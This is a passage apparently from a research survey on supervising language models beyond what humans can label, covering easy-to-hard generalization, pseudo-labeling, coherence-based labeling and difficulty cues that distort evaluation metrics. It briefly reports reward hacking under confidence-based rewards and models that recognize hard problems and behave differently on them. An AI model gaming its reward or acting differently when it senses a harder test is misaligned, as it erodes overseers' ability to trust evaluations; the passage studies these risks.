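The best reinforcement learning runs solved 26 additional problems, of which 23 were easy and three were from the hard tier. A gain of three cannot be statistically significant in a paired comparison, even if the new model still solved every problem that the old one had solved.

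The PPO run with hard questions also had the reward model and the run without them did not, so the PPO rows do not isolate the effect of the hard questions. Only the DPO rows differ in the questions alone, and there the model trained with hard questions solved 14 fewer hard problems. Chance is a less likely explanation for this difference, which would be significant if the two models' results differed on about 50 problems or fewer. They could have differed on at most 70.

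DPO on all questions did little better when given the true answers to the hard ones, so a poor reward model is probably not the main problem. With those answers, the trained model solved 32 hard problems, still fewer than before any reinforcement learning. The pairing rule may be part of the problem. It accepts two solutions only if their scores differ by more than 1, where a correct final answer is worth 1 and the reward model adds up to 1 more. Without an answer check, the scores of two solutions could differ by at most 1, so the rule as stated would have excluded every hard question whose answer was withheld. The run must not have followed the rule exactly.

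These results give little evidence that practice on unanswered questions improved the generator. The evidence for using the reward model to choose among solutions is much stronger.

### Do evaluators generalize better than generators?

Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting helped more on harder problems, and they conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do. But the majority answer is wrong more often on hard problems, so a reward model has more mistakes to correct. It could therefore help more on hard problems even if its judgments were less accurate than on easy ones.

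Their generators also showed no clear failure to generalize. The 7b model solved 39 hard problems after fine-tuning on easy solutions, 36 after fine-tuning on all levels, and 40 after fine-tuning on hard solutions only. A direct test of the claim would train a generator and an evaluator on the easy tier, train a second copy of each on the hard tier, and compare the SGR of the two pairs. No later study described here runs this test, though several test parts of the claim.

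One part is that checking is easier than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) asked three strong models to mark the steps of their own solutions to very hard, open-ended mathematics problems. The share of steps they marked correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. This is a low bar, since approving every step would make the two shares equal. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can reliably score correct responses above incorrect ones and still have almost no chance of writing a correct one. The proof shows that such a gap is possible but does not establish how large it is for real models.

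Evaluators also get worse as problems get harder. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that on the hardest problems, replacing a weak verifier with a stronger one stopped helping. Even the best verifiers could solve at most 60% of those problems themselves. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured how well a specialized process reward model finds the first wrong step in a solution. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 on grade-school problems and 0.65 on olympiad problems from Omni-MATH.

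Generators trained by newer methods can do fairly well without an evaluator. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on short planning problems and tested them on longer ones. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved performance on the longer problems, and reinforcement learning generalized best. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, however, reports limited transfer that varies with the dataset and model family.

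*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) also emphasizes the limits. A model trained by reinforcement learning on level 1 problems scored 52% on level 5, while one trained on level 5 scored 94.5% on level 1. But level 1 is easier for any model, so these two scores are of little use in judging which training was better. It is more useful to compare both models on level 5.

#### A newer reward without an answer key

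Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the closest modern counterpart to the reinforcement learning experiment. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH problems from levels 3–5, while a judge without access to the answer key estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They compared this with training on the answer key and on random rewards.

Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the judge, 76.9% with the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards. On the 134 level 5 problems, accuracy with the judge rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. This is much stronger evidence than a gain of three problems, and the random-reward run makes it unlikely that training by itself caused the improvement.

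However, the experiment does not simulate a labeling gap. The judge has about 15 times as many parameters as the model in training, and in a real gap no such judge would exist for the strongest model. Agnihotri and Kapoor also adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 labeled solutions of mixed difficulty, so some hard labels probably influenced the reward.

The judge did worse when training used only the 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed. Level 5 accuracy reached 48.9% with the judge and 50.6% with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge also gave these answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17% were. It approved 65% of the correct answers and 9–10% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were so common, only about 58% of the answers it approved would have been right. With the same error rates and an equal mix of right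 and wrong answers, that figure would be 87%. An evaluator that looks dependable on the easy tier can therefore be much less so on the hard tier, even if its error rates stay the same.

### Letting the model label the hard questions

A method can also work without a separate judge by treating the model's own most common answer as correct. Researchers call this substitute for the real label a *pseudo-label*. The model gets a reward whenever its solution matches the pseudo-label.

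*Label-free steering* (2026) proves that if the model's most common answer is correct, the chance that the majority vote is wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of solutions. In the hallway problem, the most common answer, 36, was wrong, so more solutions would only have made it more likely to win the vote. Training would then have rewarded the model for mixing up hours and seconds. *TraPO* (2025) describes this as a vicious loop and adds labeled examples to break it. *GeoMin* (2026) says that rewards based only on a model's confidence or agreement often lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises but the answers don't improve, and to a late collapse of training.

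Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, combined pseudo-labels with easy labels in a setup that closely matches a labeling gap. They took 20,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, where difficulty is rated on the Art of Problem Solving scale. The method could use both the questions and answers for 2,000 problems rated 3.0 to 4.5, but only the questions for the other 18,000, rated 5.0 to 10.0.

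Their method, EasyRL, starts with reinforcement learning on the easy problems. The model then answers each hard question twice and accepts the answer as a pseudo-label if both attempts agree. For some of the other questions, it reviews its conflicting answers and chooses one, and it leaves the most uncertain questions for later. After another round of reinforcement learning, the model tries the remaining questions again. After three rounds, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% after training on the easy labels alone and 49.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning with all 20,000 answers.

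The lead over full supervision is too small to mean much. Each benchmark counts equally in the average, and the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so a single AIME answer moves the average by 0.7 points. The gain over easy labels alone is larger, but it was measured on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Wu and colleagues found could complete MATH-500 problems from memory. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from another model family, rose from 21.4% to 24.9%, but three more correct AIME answers account for over half of that gain, and its MATH score did not change.

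Yu and colleagues also measured how much each part of EasyRL contributed to the average score on the mathematics benchmarks and GPQA. Leaving out the training on easy labels lowered the average by 2.0 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.5 points for the 7-billion one. Replacing the selection of pseudo-labels with ordinary unsupervised training lowered it by 5.3 and 3.9 points, respectively. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on human labels for easy problems.

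A better score does not prove that the pseudo-labels were right, either. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels matched the true answers, yet the model had improved on two mathematics contests. The study suggests that training on so few problems changes the model only locally, which would explain why the training did no harm but does not fully explain the gains.

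### Internal coherence maximization

Majority voting treats every question separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for a set of labels that fit together across a whole dataset. Their method, internal coherence maximization, uses no human labels at all. It works on tasks where the model judges claims true or false, such as "this solution is correct", and gives each possible set of labels a score:

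score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To measure mutual predictability, the method hides one label at a time, computes the probability the pretrained model gives that label based on all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, weighting the sum by a constant α. A set of labels scores well if the model can recognize a single idea behind it. For example, if "honesty is more harmless than lying" is labeled true, the model should give a high probability to the label "true" for "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Labeling everything true would also be predictable, so the method subtracts points for contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to one problem as correct.

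Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from bad initial labels. The final labels then serve as training data.

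The resulting model reached 77.0% accuracy on GSM8K solutions, compared with 78.1% after training on the true labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. Wen and colleagues found these results suspiciously good, so they repeated the experiment with a file from which they had removed the labels, and one of the researchers reproduced the result with separate code.

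In the experiment most relevant to a labeling gap, the task was to identify which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five human annotators averaged 60% accuracy, while the coherence method reached 79.7% and training on true labels reached 80.5%. The true labels came from what the bloggers had said about themselves, so no one had to infer them from the posts. Such records can provide withheld labels for tasks too hard even for experts.

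The method can only find ideas that the model already associates with the task. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. They also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with coherence labels and one with human labels. The two were equal on average, but the coherence version scored lower on mathematics and coding, where careful human labels add the most.

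A few labeled poems would presumably have revealed the preference for the sun, which is the argument for adding easy labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument. Many rules can fit a small set of labels, and coherence favors the rules most natural to the pretrained model. Canavan and colleagues hoped that unsupervised training would find the prominent ideas in the hard data and that easy labels would rule out the wrong ones, but their methods combining the two helped only some of the time.

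### What withheld answers can reveal about these methods

The experimenter can use the withheld answers to score the pseudo-labels as well as the final model. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) uses true answers to repeat majority-vote training with the wrong votes removed. The difference between the two runs shows how much harm the wrong votes did. The second run uses hidden answers, so it can only serve as a diagnostic.

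To find out what the hard questions contributed, the experimenter should compare training on them with training on the same number of additional easy questions, using the same reward. Without this control, a gain might come from additional training of any kind. Training on the hard questions without the easy questions' labels shows whether the human supervision mattered.

Contamination is harder to rule out, because a model's answers may agree with each other when it has memorized them. Wen and colleagues point out that their untrained Llama models scored close to chance, which makes memorization seem less likely, but the models may recall memorized answers only after training.

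These methods also rely on each question having one short answer, so that a program can tell when two solutions agree. Every question in a hidden tier of MATH has one, but open problems may not. Two correct proofs of an open conjecture may have hardly a line in common, and some open questions may turn out to be badly posed, in which case the model's most common answer would be wrong however often it appeared.

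## Testing how the result changes as the gap widens

Training on levels 1–3 of MATH and testing on levels 4–5 measures easy-to-hard generalization at a single distance. In practice, the hardest problems people can label might be slightly or far easier than the ones they care about. One method might recover 90% of the supervision gap across one level and 20% across four, while another recovers 90% at both distances. A single split measures each method at only one distance, so it can't show whether recovery falls as the gap widens.

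### How to trace the curve

Let A(a, b) be the accuracy on tier b after training on tier a, and let A(0, b) be the floor on tier b. The Supervision Gap Recovered then depends on both tiers:

SGR(a, b) = (A(a, b) − A(0, b)) / (A(b, b) − A(0, b))

The experimenter can widen the gap by lowering the training tier, a, or by raising the test tier, b. Lowering a is cleaner because the test questions, the floor and the ceiling all stay the same, so any two points on the curve allow a paired comparison. In MATH, the experimenter would train each model on level 4, 3, 2 or 1 and test them all on level 5.

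Raising the test tier is closer to what happens when people give a model increasingly hard work. But accuracy usually falls on harder questions however the model was trained, so each new test tier needs its own floor and ceiling. If accuracy drops from 60% to 30%, the easy labels may have stopped helping, or the ceiling may have dropped just as far.

Every training set should contain the same number of examples as the smallest tier. Level 1 of MATH has about a third as many problems as level 5, so an experimenter who used every available problem would shrink the training set while widening the gap, and could mistake the effect of less data for weaker generalization.

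The experimenter also has to choose between a cutoff ("everything up to level 3") and a band ("level 3 only"). A cutoff is more realistic, since people would label every problem they could, but lowering it also reduces the variety of the training problems, so a band isolates difficulty better.

### Chess puzzles far above the training range

Besides their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues ran some that trained models on easy examples with correct labels. In one, they fine-tuned models on Lichess chess puzzles rated below a cutoff of 800, 900, 1000, 1100, 1200 or 1300. Each training set had 50,000 puzzles, except at the 800 cutoff, where there were only enough for 25,000. The hard tier was every puzzle rated above 2000.

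The easy-trained models generally beat their zero-shot scores across puzzles of all ratings combined, but on the hard tier they did about as well as zero-shot or slightly worse. The benefit often extended past the cutoff, to ratings of 1500 or higher, then disappeared at higher ratings.

By the Elo formula, a player rated 1200 should solve a 1500-rated puzzle about 15% of the time and a 2000-rated puzzle about 1% of the time. Training on puzzles rated up to 1200 and testing on those above 2000 is therefore a much bigger jump than in most experiments. The ratings are an imperfect measure here because they describe a puzzle's whole sequence of moves, and the models had to predict only the first.

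The models had already seen many games by strong players, so their floor was high, which may explain why training could hurt their performance. Burns and colleagues observed that training on easy puzzles made the models better at easy puzzles and worse at hard ones.

#### Difficulty graded by models

For language tasks without difficulty ratings, Burns and colleagues graded each question by the smallest model that answered it correctly, provided that all the larger models did too. They then gradually raised the maximum difficulty of the training examples, keeping their number and the test set fixed. Accuracy generally rose as they admitted harder examples, which shows that correct labels alone don't solve the problem. For small models, it rose and then fell, usually once the examples became too hard for the model to fit. Large models often did well after training only on easy examples. However,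 the test set covered all difficulties, so these curves don't isolate performance on hard questions.

The team also had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions and say which was easier, then turned its answers into Elo scores. On MATH, the scores rose with the five difficulty levels assigned by humans. On some language tasks, they matched other measures of difficulty poorly, partly because GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder even when the added context made them easier for small models.

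In preliminary results, models trained on the 30% or 50% of questions that GPT-4 rated easiest generalized very well. Burns and colleagues warn that noise in the ratings could be the cause. If GPT-4 rates some hard questions as easy, the model trains on labels for hard questions, and its performance appears to fall less as the gap widens than it otherwise would.

### From third grade to college

Hase and colleagues lowered the training tier instead. They kept the college science and mathematics questions from MMLU as the test, and replaced the high school examples in Llama-2-70b's prompt with eighth-grade and then third-grade questions from ARC. The SGR was 97% with high school examples, 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

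The decline is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The floor and the ceiling were only 5.3 points apart, so the drop from 74% to 57% is about 0.9 points of accuracy, or about five of the 603 questions. The step from high school to eighth grade also switches the questions from MMLU to ARC, so only the step from eighth to third grade stays within one dataset.

Trivial questions about cheese and washing dishes gave Llama-2-70b an SGR of 81% on the same college tier, which makes the result harder to interpret. The third-grade science questions may have recovered more than half of the gap just by showing the model how to answer a multiple-choice question.

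Hase and colleagues also tested a middle tier on other datasets. Llama-2-70b scored 24.7% on GSM8K's hard tier with middle-tier examples, which had four or five steps. This was 3.5 points lower than with hard examples and one point higher than with easy ones, so most of the loss came from switching from hard to middle-tier examples. On StrategyQA, the score with middle-tier examples was 67.6%, which was 0.7 points lower than with hard examples and 1.4 points higher than with easy ones. There were too few test questions to determine the shape of either curve reliably, but neither shows a sudden collapse.

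### Ten tiers of model difficulty

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi and colleagues ranked the questions in six datasets by Rasch difficulty and split each dataset into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each bin, and tested each of the 420 resulting models on the other nine bins.

Gains over zero-shot were largest near the training bin and shrank with distance in both directions. After training on the easiest MMLU-Pro bin, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved on nearby bins but did much worse from the middle of the difficulty scale upward. Some combinations scored below zero-shot. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions.

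The results also differed by dataset. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalized moderately and the Llama models almost not at all. On ARC, training changed very little anywhere in the grid. This is weak evidence against easy-to-hard generalization, because even training on questions from a neighboring difficulty bin made little difference.

The grid has no ceiling for comparison, because Kordi and colleagues left out the cells where the training and test bins were the same. In those cells, the model would have been answering its own training questions. Filling them properly would have required splitting each bin in two, and most bins were already small. An ARC bin has 117 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points, which makes the overall pattern much more trustworthy than any single cell.

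### Reinforcement learning across wider gaps

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 used reinforcement learning to train models on easy problems and tested them on harder ones. Their results range from no generalization to nearly complete generalization.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to act in five simulated environments, including an online shop and a household. They split the tasks into two tiers by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded in eight attempts. The table gives that model's success rates on the hard tier and the SGR calculated from them. The last column gives the SGR for the 3B model.

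| Environment | Untrained | Easy-trained | Hard-trained | SGR | SGR, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 17.4% | 77.5% | 81.4% | 94% | 88% |
| SearchQA (questions with web search) | 10.4% | 21.1% | 27.0% | 64% | 81% |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 16.0% | 47.4% | 57.3% | 76% | 118% |
| AlfWorld (household) | 21.4% | 89.7% | 94.6% | 93% | 87% |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 47.9% | 76.1% | 77.9% | 94% | 106% |

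These gaps between floor and ceiling are much larger than the 5.3 points on MMLU, so the SGRs mean more. Much of the gain probably came from learning how each environment works, which easy tasks can teach as well as hard ones. The tiers are also noisy, so some of the hard tasks were probably ordinary tasks on which the model had been unlucky. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that, in its setting, difficulty labels based on 8 to 16 attempts reached an agreement of only 0.63 to 0.73, and projected that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts.

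#### A curve over five levels of mathematics

The experiments in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* come closer to a full curve. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five new levels, according to how much planning and abstraction each one needs. They then trained Qwen2.5 models on one level at a time. These are the scores on level 5:

| Training level | 7B, problems from the training set | 7B, separate test | 3B, separate test |
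|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 50.0% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 57.0% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 52.5% | 47.5% |

In the first column of scores, SGR rises as the gap narrows, as expected, from 0% with training on level 1 to 17% on level 2, 38% on level 3 and 42% on level 4. However, the ceiling is too high because the model that sets it, trained on level 5, was tested on its own training problems. On the separate test, that model scored lower than the one trained on level 4.

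The 3B model's curve on the separate test is steeper and has a fairer ceiling. Training on level 1 recovered 40% of the gap, and training on level 3 recovered 90%. But the scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies only 40 problems per level. The researchers also chose each model's checkpoint by its score on this test. The untrained 3B model scored 43.5% on the level 5 problems from the training set, so its floor of 22.5% on the separate test may be low partly by chance.

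#### When hard labels stop helping

A curve is uninformative where training on the hard tier doesn't help. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on either levels 1–3 or levels 1–5 of MATH. Averaged over four subjects, the 1.5B model solved 14.9% of level 5 problems after training on levels 1–3 and 12.5% after training on levels 1–5. The 3B model solved 19.0% and 18.9%.

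A smaller training set doesn't explain the advantage of easy problems. Training on a random sample of all five levels, matched in size to the easy set, gave even worse results than training on the full set. Yadav and colleagues suggest that hard problems mostly add noise to training because small models so rarely solve them. However, all the models first went through ordinary fine-tuning on a fifth of the training set, apparently unfiltered by level, so the models trained on easy problems may have seen some hard solutions.

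Some models scored higher when the gap was even wider. The 1.5B model scored 44.6% on MATH problems with numerical answers after training on GSM8K's grade-school problems, compared with 39.4% after training on MATH levels 1–3. The 3B model also did better with GSM8K, while the 0.5B model did worse. But the GSM8K runs used twice as many passes through the data and a learning rate more than three times as high, so the easier problems may not have caused the higher scores.

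Output limits can also distort results on the hardest problems. The 1.5B model gave no readable answer to 18.1% of level 5 problems, often because it reached the output limit. Counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones can show whether a drop in accuracy reflects weaker reasoning or longer solutions.

Problems written by a program allow much finer control over difficulty. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the two lowest complexity levels of various problem types and tested it on higher ones. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy on the harder problems rose by 53 points. On greatest common divisor problems, it rose from 6% to 10% at level 3 and stayed at 3% at level 5. Narrowing the gap by adding levels 3 and 4 to the training data left level 5 accuracy at 3%, which suggests a limit to what this training could teach the model.

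### Why the experiments disagree

Hase and colleagues found that easy labels were nearly as good as hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues found that the benefit seldom reached far beyond the training bin. Their experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Mostly human measures | Model failures |
| Models | Mostly base models, up to 72 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned, up to 14 billion |
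| Tiers | Two or three | Ten |
| Training | About ten examples in a prompt, or 160 for a probe or QLoRA | Five passes through a bin, changing every weight |
| Measure | Share of the gap recovered | Points above or below zero-shot |

Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their measure of difficulty, their finer bins and their wider range of datasets. No study described here, including theirs, tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time, but some of the results are relevant to them.

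Generalization can be good even when difficulty is measured by models rather than humans. Hase and colleagues graded questions by the confidence of several smaller models, and the SGR stayed high. Xi's team defined its tiers by a model's failures and also found strong generalization.

**Base or instruction-tuned models.** Xi and colleagues used two of the same instruction-tuned Qwen models as Kordi's team, so instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation either. It may still matter on ordinary question sets, where an instruction-tuned model has already been trained to answer questions and examples help it less.

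Nobody has directly tested how the number of tiers affects the result, although it would be easy. Merging Kordi's ten bins into a lower and an upper half, then retraining, would show whether averaging masks the poor results at long range. Both teams found some decline with distance, so two wide tiers may hide most of it.

The result may depend on the amount and kind of training. The SGR held up fairly well when Hase's team moved from prompts to probes and QLoRA, with GSM8K as the main exception, but none of those methods changes all of a model's weights. Kordi's team found that fine-tuning on MATH's own solutions made every model perform well below its zero-shot level, so they replaced those solutions with correct ones sampled from the models. Full fine-tuning can evidently damage an instruction-tuned model for reasons unrelated to problem difficulty.

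*Wan-R1* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning more directly, by training video models to solve mazes using only easy examples. After supervised fine-tuning, the score fell from 40.1% on easy mazes to 6.0% on hard ones. With reinforcement learning, it fell from 97.0% to 57.2%. The reinforcement learning model lost more points but kept a much larger share of its score. It still scored 96.2% on hard three-dimensional mazes, so the gap between easy and hard was evidently wider for some kinds of maze than for others.

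**The floor.** Different floors probably explain much of the disagreement, though this too is untested. Llama-2-70b gained 5.2 points from high school examples, which was 97% of the available gain. In Kordi's grid, the same 5.2 points would look modest because no ceiling would be shown with them.

ARC would be a good dataset for settling this question because its questions have both school grades and Rasch scores. An experimenter could take the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, train both on equal numbers of questions chosen by each measure, and measure a separate floor and ceiling for each test tier.

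### Which gap a labeling gap resembles

Even if Kordi's results hold up perfectly, they concern a different question, because a labeling gap depends on what people can label. People who can label only easy problems could still label some outside the easiest bin, as the question about the rolling ball shows.

Human and model difficulty are only weakly related, so a training set chosen by human difficulty would draw on nearly all ten bins and include correct labels for many questions of the kind that models fail. Kordi and colleagues make a similar point to explain why human measures might produce more optimistic results. This overlap is realistic for a labeling gap, though they treat it as a flaw in those measures.

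This reply is limited because people most need help with problems that are hard for both them and the model. A model that already solves a problem gains little from more supervision. The most relevant experiment would train on everything people find easy and test on questions that both people and models tend to fail. Kordi's results are a reason to expect a lower score on those questions than on a hard tier chosen by human difficulty alone.

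### Extending the curve past the last labeled tier

People who really can't label the hardest problems could still measure part of the curve. If they can label everything up to eighth grade, they can train on third-grade questions and test on questions from grades four to eight. They would then have to guess how the curve continues beyond eighth grade, where they have no labels.

The guess assumes that whatever makes problems harder within the labeled range keeps making them harder in the same way beyond it. This is most plausible when the next tier is only slightly harder and its problems differ only in degree, such as a calculation with 12 steps instead of 10. It is also more plausible if the curve is smooth over many tiers and looks similar for several datasets and models.

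The experimenter can check the assumption within the labeled range by hiding the top tier, predicting its score from the lower ones and comparing the prediction with the result. The chess experiment shows why this is worth doing. Someone who tested the easy-trained models only on puzzles rated up to 1500 would often have seen an improvement over zero-shot, and might have expected at least a small one above 2000, but there was none. A successful check supports extrapolating across one more gap of about the same size, but not to arbitrarily hard problems.

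Extrapolation is much riskier if it goes from problems the model sometimes solves to problems it never solves. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025), reinforcement learning brought the largest gains on test problems that the model had already solved about 60% of the time, and it didn't help the model solve any test problem it had been unable to solve before. A trend fitted to tiers where the model occasionally succeeds might therefore abruptly stop holding at the first tier where it never does, and people with no labels for that tier couldn't tell that they had reached it.

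The assumption also fails when harder problems need a new idea. In one *OMEGA* experiment, the training problems were polynomial equations that a model could solve by listing the possible rational roots and trying each one. The test included x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which requires a clever substitution instead. In most tests of this kind, training raised accuracy on the familiar problems but left it near zero on the new ones. Adding more tiers of the familiar problems wouldn't have revealed this, because the same method would have worked on all of them.

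## Finding and removing cues that reveal a problem's difficulty

When an experimenter replaces third-grade science questions with college ones, the new questions are harder, but they also use more technical words and come from a different dataset. Any feature that reveals which tier a problem belongs to is a *difficulty cue*. Some cues are visible in the problem's text, and others exist only in the model's internal activations.

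Cues can spoil the test in two ways. A method may use a problem's difficulty to guess whether an answer is right, without examining the answer. The model may also recognize hard problems and behave differently on them, in which case good behavior on the easy tier is weak evidence of good behavior on the hard tier.

### Where the cues are

Some cues are so obvious that a program could find them by counting words, which was enough to tell the easy tier's number comparisons from the hard tier's worked solutions in the experiments by Canavan and colleagues. The number of answer options can be just as revealing. MMLU offers four per question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that the makers of MMLU-Pro filtered out questions that most models found easy and raised the number of options to ten. If the easy tier came from MMLU and the hard tier from MMLU-Pro, counting the options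 would usually reveal the tier.

The form of the answer can also reveal difficulty, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on an open one. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) found this cue in several datasets used to train hallucination predictors. Such a predictor reads a model's activations before the model answers and estimates whether the answer will be wrong. It is meant to detect the model's knowledge, but it can do well just by recognizing the type of question or its topic. In one dataset of facts, Llama 3 8B was mostly right on some topics and mostly wrong on others.

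A problem's topic should reveal less about its difficulty in MATH, because MATH's levels compare each problem only with others in the same subject. How much length and notation reveal varies between datasets, so an experimenter has to measure it for each one.

### Difficulty inside the model

A model's activations can reveal a problem's difficulty even when its surface features don't. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty ratings in *Easy2Hard-Bench*. For ratings based on people's results, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 on AMC contest problems and 0.81 on Codeforces programming problems. On GSM8K, where the ratings are based on language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58.

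Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode how hard a problem is for humans better than how hard it is for models. The comparison is weak because the two kinds of difficulty rating covered different problems, and grade-school word problems may be harder to rank. A follow-up paper, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), avoids this flaw by predicting both kinds of difficulty for the same AMC problems. It also tests two text-only baselines, one using the problem's word frequencies and the other only its length. The table gives the range of rank correlations across two Qwen models and three reasoning settings of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

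| Predictor | Human difficulty | Model difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.83–0.87 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Word frequencies | 0.72–0.74 | 0.25–0.47 |
| Question length | 0.15 | 0.19–0.30 |

Suppose an experimenter splits the AMC problems at the median difficulty into an easy tier and a hard tier. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, predictions from the activations, with their correlation of 0.85, would place about 83% of the problems in the right tier. Word frequencies would place about 77% correctly and length about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the cue is therefore in the vocabulary, though the activations contain more.

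Difficulty for humans and difficulty for the model also turned out to be separate signals. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it solved more problems and its own success became harder to predict from its activations, but human difficulty stayed about as easy to predict from them. The model wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

The cue isn't tied to English wording either. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, had a language model translate the AMC problems into 20 other languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes reached an average correlation of 0.82 in the language they were trained on and 0.78 in the others. But numbers and formulas look much the same in every language, so notation may explain part of this transfer.

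### When difficulty stands in for the answer

Suppose a method has to judge whether candidate solutions are correct, with 100 solutions in each tier. In the easy tier 70% are correct, and in the hard tier 20% are. A scorer that never reads the solutions gives every easy solution a 1 and every hard one a 0.

The AUROC compares each correct solution with each incorrect one. There are 90 correct and 110 incorrect solutions, which makes 9,900 pairs:

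- In 5,600 pairs, the correct solution is easy and the incorrect one is hard, so the scorer ranks them properly.
- In 600 pairs, it is the other way round, and the scorer gets them wrong.
- In 3,700 pairs, both solutions are in the same tier and tie, which counts as half.

The pooled AUROC is (5,600 + 1,850) / 9,900, or 0.75. Within either tier, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. Pooling the tiers makes the scorer look moderately good at spotting correct solutions, although it cannot do so.

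Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within groups) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between groups)

Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both items belong to the same group. In the example, λ is 37% and the AUROC between tiers is 0.90. Each of Bulut's groups consists of several attempts at one problem. With many problems, λ is close to zero, so the pooled figure measures almost only how well the method tells problems apart.

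A predictor can score well on pooled data but much worse within a single task or question. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied programs that predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will fail. More than 99.93% of their pairs of attempts involved different tasks or different agents. A predictor given only each task's failure rate had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, but exactly 0.50 within a task. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested whether measures of a model's confidence indicate a correct answer. One measure had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but when both answers were to the same question, it ranked the correct one higher only 58.3% of the time.

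Bulut re-examined one such result, that a probe could predict from a solution's first four tokens (words or pieces of words) whether it would be correct. Bulut rebuilt the experiment from public data with 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. But on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions to compare, the same probe scored 0.496 within a problem, which is about chance. Its pooled score came from detecting which problem the model was working on. Probes trained to compare attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 at best, and most of that signal came from three problems.

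A method trained on easy problems can learn this shortcut without seeing any hard labels, because the easy tier varies in difficulty too. In MATH, wrong solutions are usually more common at level 3 than at level 1, so a reward model can learn from the labels to give low scores to anything that looks difficult. On the hard tier, the model would then tend to rank level 4 solutions above level 5 ones, which beats chance because level 4 solutions are usually correct more often. Evaluating methods only on the hard tier therefore reduces the shortcut's effect but doesn't remove it.

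Pooling can also reverse a comparison. A method that ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one 60% of the time, whatever their tiers, has a pooled AUROC of 0.60, which is lower than that of the scorer that ignores the solutions. For this reason, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does not use pooled AUROC as a headline figure.

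This shortcut cannot improve results when a reward model chooses among solutions to one problem, as in the weighted voting that Sun and colleagues used. A score based only on the problem gives every solution the same weight, which produces an ordinary majority vote. Any improvement over majority voting therefore has to come from differences among the solutions.

### When the model behaves differently on hard problems

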